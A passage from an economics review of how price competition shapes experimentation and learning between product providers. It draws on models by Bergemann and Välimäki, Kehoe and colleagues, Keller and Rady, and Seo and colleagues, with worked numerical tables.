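This is probably because of the pricing rule above, under which a user who picks the better option pays the full difference in value between the two and so gets only the second-best option's value. Suppose A is an established product worth exactly 0.5 and B is the new one.

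| Average per visit | Before anyone tries B | After everyone knows B's value |
|---|---|---|
| User, after paying | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Both providers together | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Information raises the total but leaves users 0.2 worse off per visit, because it reveals that two similar-looking products are very different, which lets the better one's provider charge a high price. A single returning user would demand compensation for the whole loss. With many users, whoever tries B considers only their own share of the loss, so B's provider can buy trials too cheaply. This account is simplified because it uses the prices from the single-user case. In a related working paper, *Market Experimentation and Pricing*, Bergemann and Välimäki call the excess experimentation surprising and attribute it to effects that buyers ignore.

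They also prove that if the new product launches in many separate markets, sales approach the efficient path as the number of markets grows. This is plausibly because a trial in one market informs all the others, so quality becomes clear after a tiny share of total sales, leaving little room for inefficiency.

According to Kehoe and colleagues, Eeckhout and Weng (2015) extended the 2000 model and found that the cautious equilibrium is efficient only if both products' results are equally informative relative to their noise. Otherwise it leads to too much experimentation. This happens in the 2000 model because everyone already knows the established product's quality, so its results yield no information.

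When users have different tastes, there can be too much experimentation at one time and too little at another. In their 1997 paper, *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, Bergemann and Välimäki found that a new product sells too much early on and too little later. QuantEcon's *Market Diffusion with Two-Sided Learning*, an online lecture on that paper, works through an example in which the established product is worth 4 and the new one either 3.1 or 4.9, plus up to 1 for how well either suits a particular user. Its formulas give these market shares for the new product:

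| Probability that the new product is good | Efficient share | Efficient share if learning had no value | Equilibrium share | Equilibrium share if learning had no value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30% | 14% | 39% | 38% |
| 0.2 | 43% | 23% | 43% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 86% | 63% | 62% |

Users experiment too much when the probability that the new product is good is below 0.2, and too little when it is above 0.2. When the new provider is small, it loses little by cutting its price to win one more user, while the large established provider would have to cut its price for all its users. Once the new product looks good, the new provider is the larger one and loses more from a price cut.

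The last two columns are almost the same, though, so most of the excess and shortfall comes from ordinary pricing and would exist even if nobody cared about learning. At a probability of 0.5, the value of information should raise the new product's share by 17 percentage points, but price competition raises it by only 2.

Those 2 points come from the established provider, which charges more than it would in a one-off contest and so gives up some users. It does this to find out how good its rival is, which it can learn only from its rival's sales. In this model, it values that information exactly twice as much as the new provider does.

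### Control over how much users learn, but not what

In Bergemann and Välimäki's models, a low price brings more trials of a fixed product. Aridor and colleagues point out that a provider may not want those trials, since they hurt it if the product is bad. But a provider with a bandit algorithm also wants to find its bad options, so that it can stop using them. A planner would assign users to products, while the firms only set prices, so one can compare the outcomes of competition and planning but not the algorithms.

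It matters just as much that everyone sees every result. A provider that is behind therefore knows as much as the leader, unlike in the duopoly without prices, and can win users back as soon as its product looks better.

Kehoe and colleagues model two providers that each offer several varieties of a product, some more informative than others about the user's taste. Given the varieties on offer, the user still ends up with the efficient provider. But each provider picks the variety that is best for itself and the user together, and ignores its rival's future profits.

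For example, suppose a user will make two visits and has an even chance of liking provider 1's style. Provider 1's regular option is worth 1 to a user who likes the style and 0.2 to one who doesn't, but its results are so noisy that one visit reveals almost nothing about which type the user is. Its test option is worth 0.88 to a user who likes the style and 0.22 to one who doesn't, and one visit reveals the user's type. Provider 2 has an option worth exactly 0.5.

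| Total over two visits | Test option first | Regular option twice |
|---|---|---|
| All three parties | 0.55 + 0.75 = 1.30 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 |
| Provider 1 and the user | 0.55 + 0.61 = 1.16 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.20 |

The test is worth running, but provider 1 doesn't run it. If the user turns out to dislike its style, provider 2 gets the second visit and charges 0.5 − 0.22 = 0.28 for it, and provider 1 gets none of that money. Kehoe and colleagues also describe the opposite distortion, in which a provider uses too informative an option because a bad result on the less informative one would probably send the user to its rival. So price competition reliably produces efficient exploration only if providers have no choice about what to test, all of a provider's varieties are equally informative, or at least two providers offer every variety.

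These models let providers tailor the price to each user's history. Kehoe and colleagues used eBay sales from 2014 to 2017 to estimate how such pricing would affect buyers of Apple and Samsung devices. They estimated that a significant fraction of buyers would be better off than with uniform prices, mainly those who like the two brands about equally. Buyers who are a good match for only one brand would pay more, as one would expect if users end up with the value of their second-best option.

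### Prices as experiments on demand

Godfrey Keller and Sven Rady studied a different kind of exploration in *Price Dispersion and Learning in a Dynamic Differentiated Goods Duopoly* (2003). Two firms know their products but don't know whether customers currently see the products as close substitutes or as very different. The customers' view changes over time, and the firms learn about it from how much each sells.

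If both firms charge the same price, they split the market evenly whether or not their products are close substitutes, so they learn little about how substitutable the products are. If one charges more, it loses many customers when the products are close substitutes and few when they aren't. The 1999 version, *Market Experimentation in a Dynamic Differentiated-Goods Duopoly*, explains that the firms learn more from a wider price gap. When this information is worth little, both charge what they would if they didn't think ahead. When it is worth more, they deliberately set different prices, in cycles. This is most likely when the market changes fairly often, but not so often that what they learn is soon out of date.

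The firms are exploring how users choose, which the earlier models take as given. Nobody receives a worse product so that a firm can learn. There is also no death spiral because, as Aridor and colleagues note, a firm doesn't lose data when it loses a customer. However, Stern and Birge (2020), in *Dynamic Learning in Strategic Pricing Games*, observe that a monopolist should vary its prices enough to learn demand fully, whereas a firm with rivals may find learning less valuable because they learn from its price changes too.

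### Marketplaces that copy successful products

*Understanding Strategic Platform Entry and Seller Exploration* (Seo, Wang and Parkes, 2026) studies sellers who explore on a marketplace whose owner may copy successful products, as Amazon does with its own brands. Sellers don't set prices, but the owner can charge them a fee. The owner also announces in advance how long it will wait before copying a successful product. Once it copies a product, it takes all of that product's revenue.

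Whether a product is worth developing depends on how long the owner waits before copying it. Suppose a risky product costs 120 to develop and has a one-in-five chance of earning 200 per period, and otherwise earns nothing. The expected revenue is 40 in the first period, and the seller discounts each later period by a further 10%. Three periods bring in 40 + 36 + 32.4 = 108.4, which is less than the development cost, and a fourth raises the total to 137.6. A seller who expects the owner to copy the product within three periods therefore won't develop it.

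In a market where the alternative to this product is a safe one that costs 50 and earns 100 or 50 with equal probability, the owner does best to wait eight periods. With that much protection, a seller whose safe product earns only 50 immediately moves on to the risky one.

Seo and colleagues conclude that a forward-looking owner encourages exploration. With one safe and three risky products, a seller tries 2.9 of the four on average if the owner never copies, and all four if the owner copies after eight periods. This is because a seller who loses a successful product has to look for another. Buyers' total reward rises from 2,510 to 3,098, while the seller's earnings fall from 876 to 551. But part of the buyers' gain comes from the model's assumption that the seller can offer only one product at a time while the owner can offer everything it has copied.

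Fees discourage exploration. With three safe products and one risky one, the owner's best policy is to charge a 40% fee and wait four periods before copying, and the seller keeps 292. Capping the fee at 20% raises the amount the seller keeps to 386 and leads the owner to copy after three periods, which is better for buyers.

Seo and colleagues also trained two competing sellers by reinforcement learning, with one seller's results visible to the other. When both sellers preferred the same popular product, the owner did best by waiting about two periods before copying, though a wait of eight would have been best for buyers, sellers and the owner combined. When one seller had a niche that the other could invade, early copying drove both into the same product, and the owner did best by waiting about eleven periods. The owner's interest in exploration therefore protects sellers only in some markets,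 so Seo and colleagues see a case for regulating how early an owner may copy.
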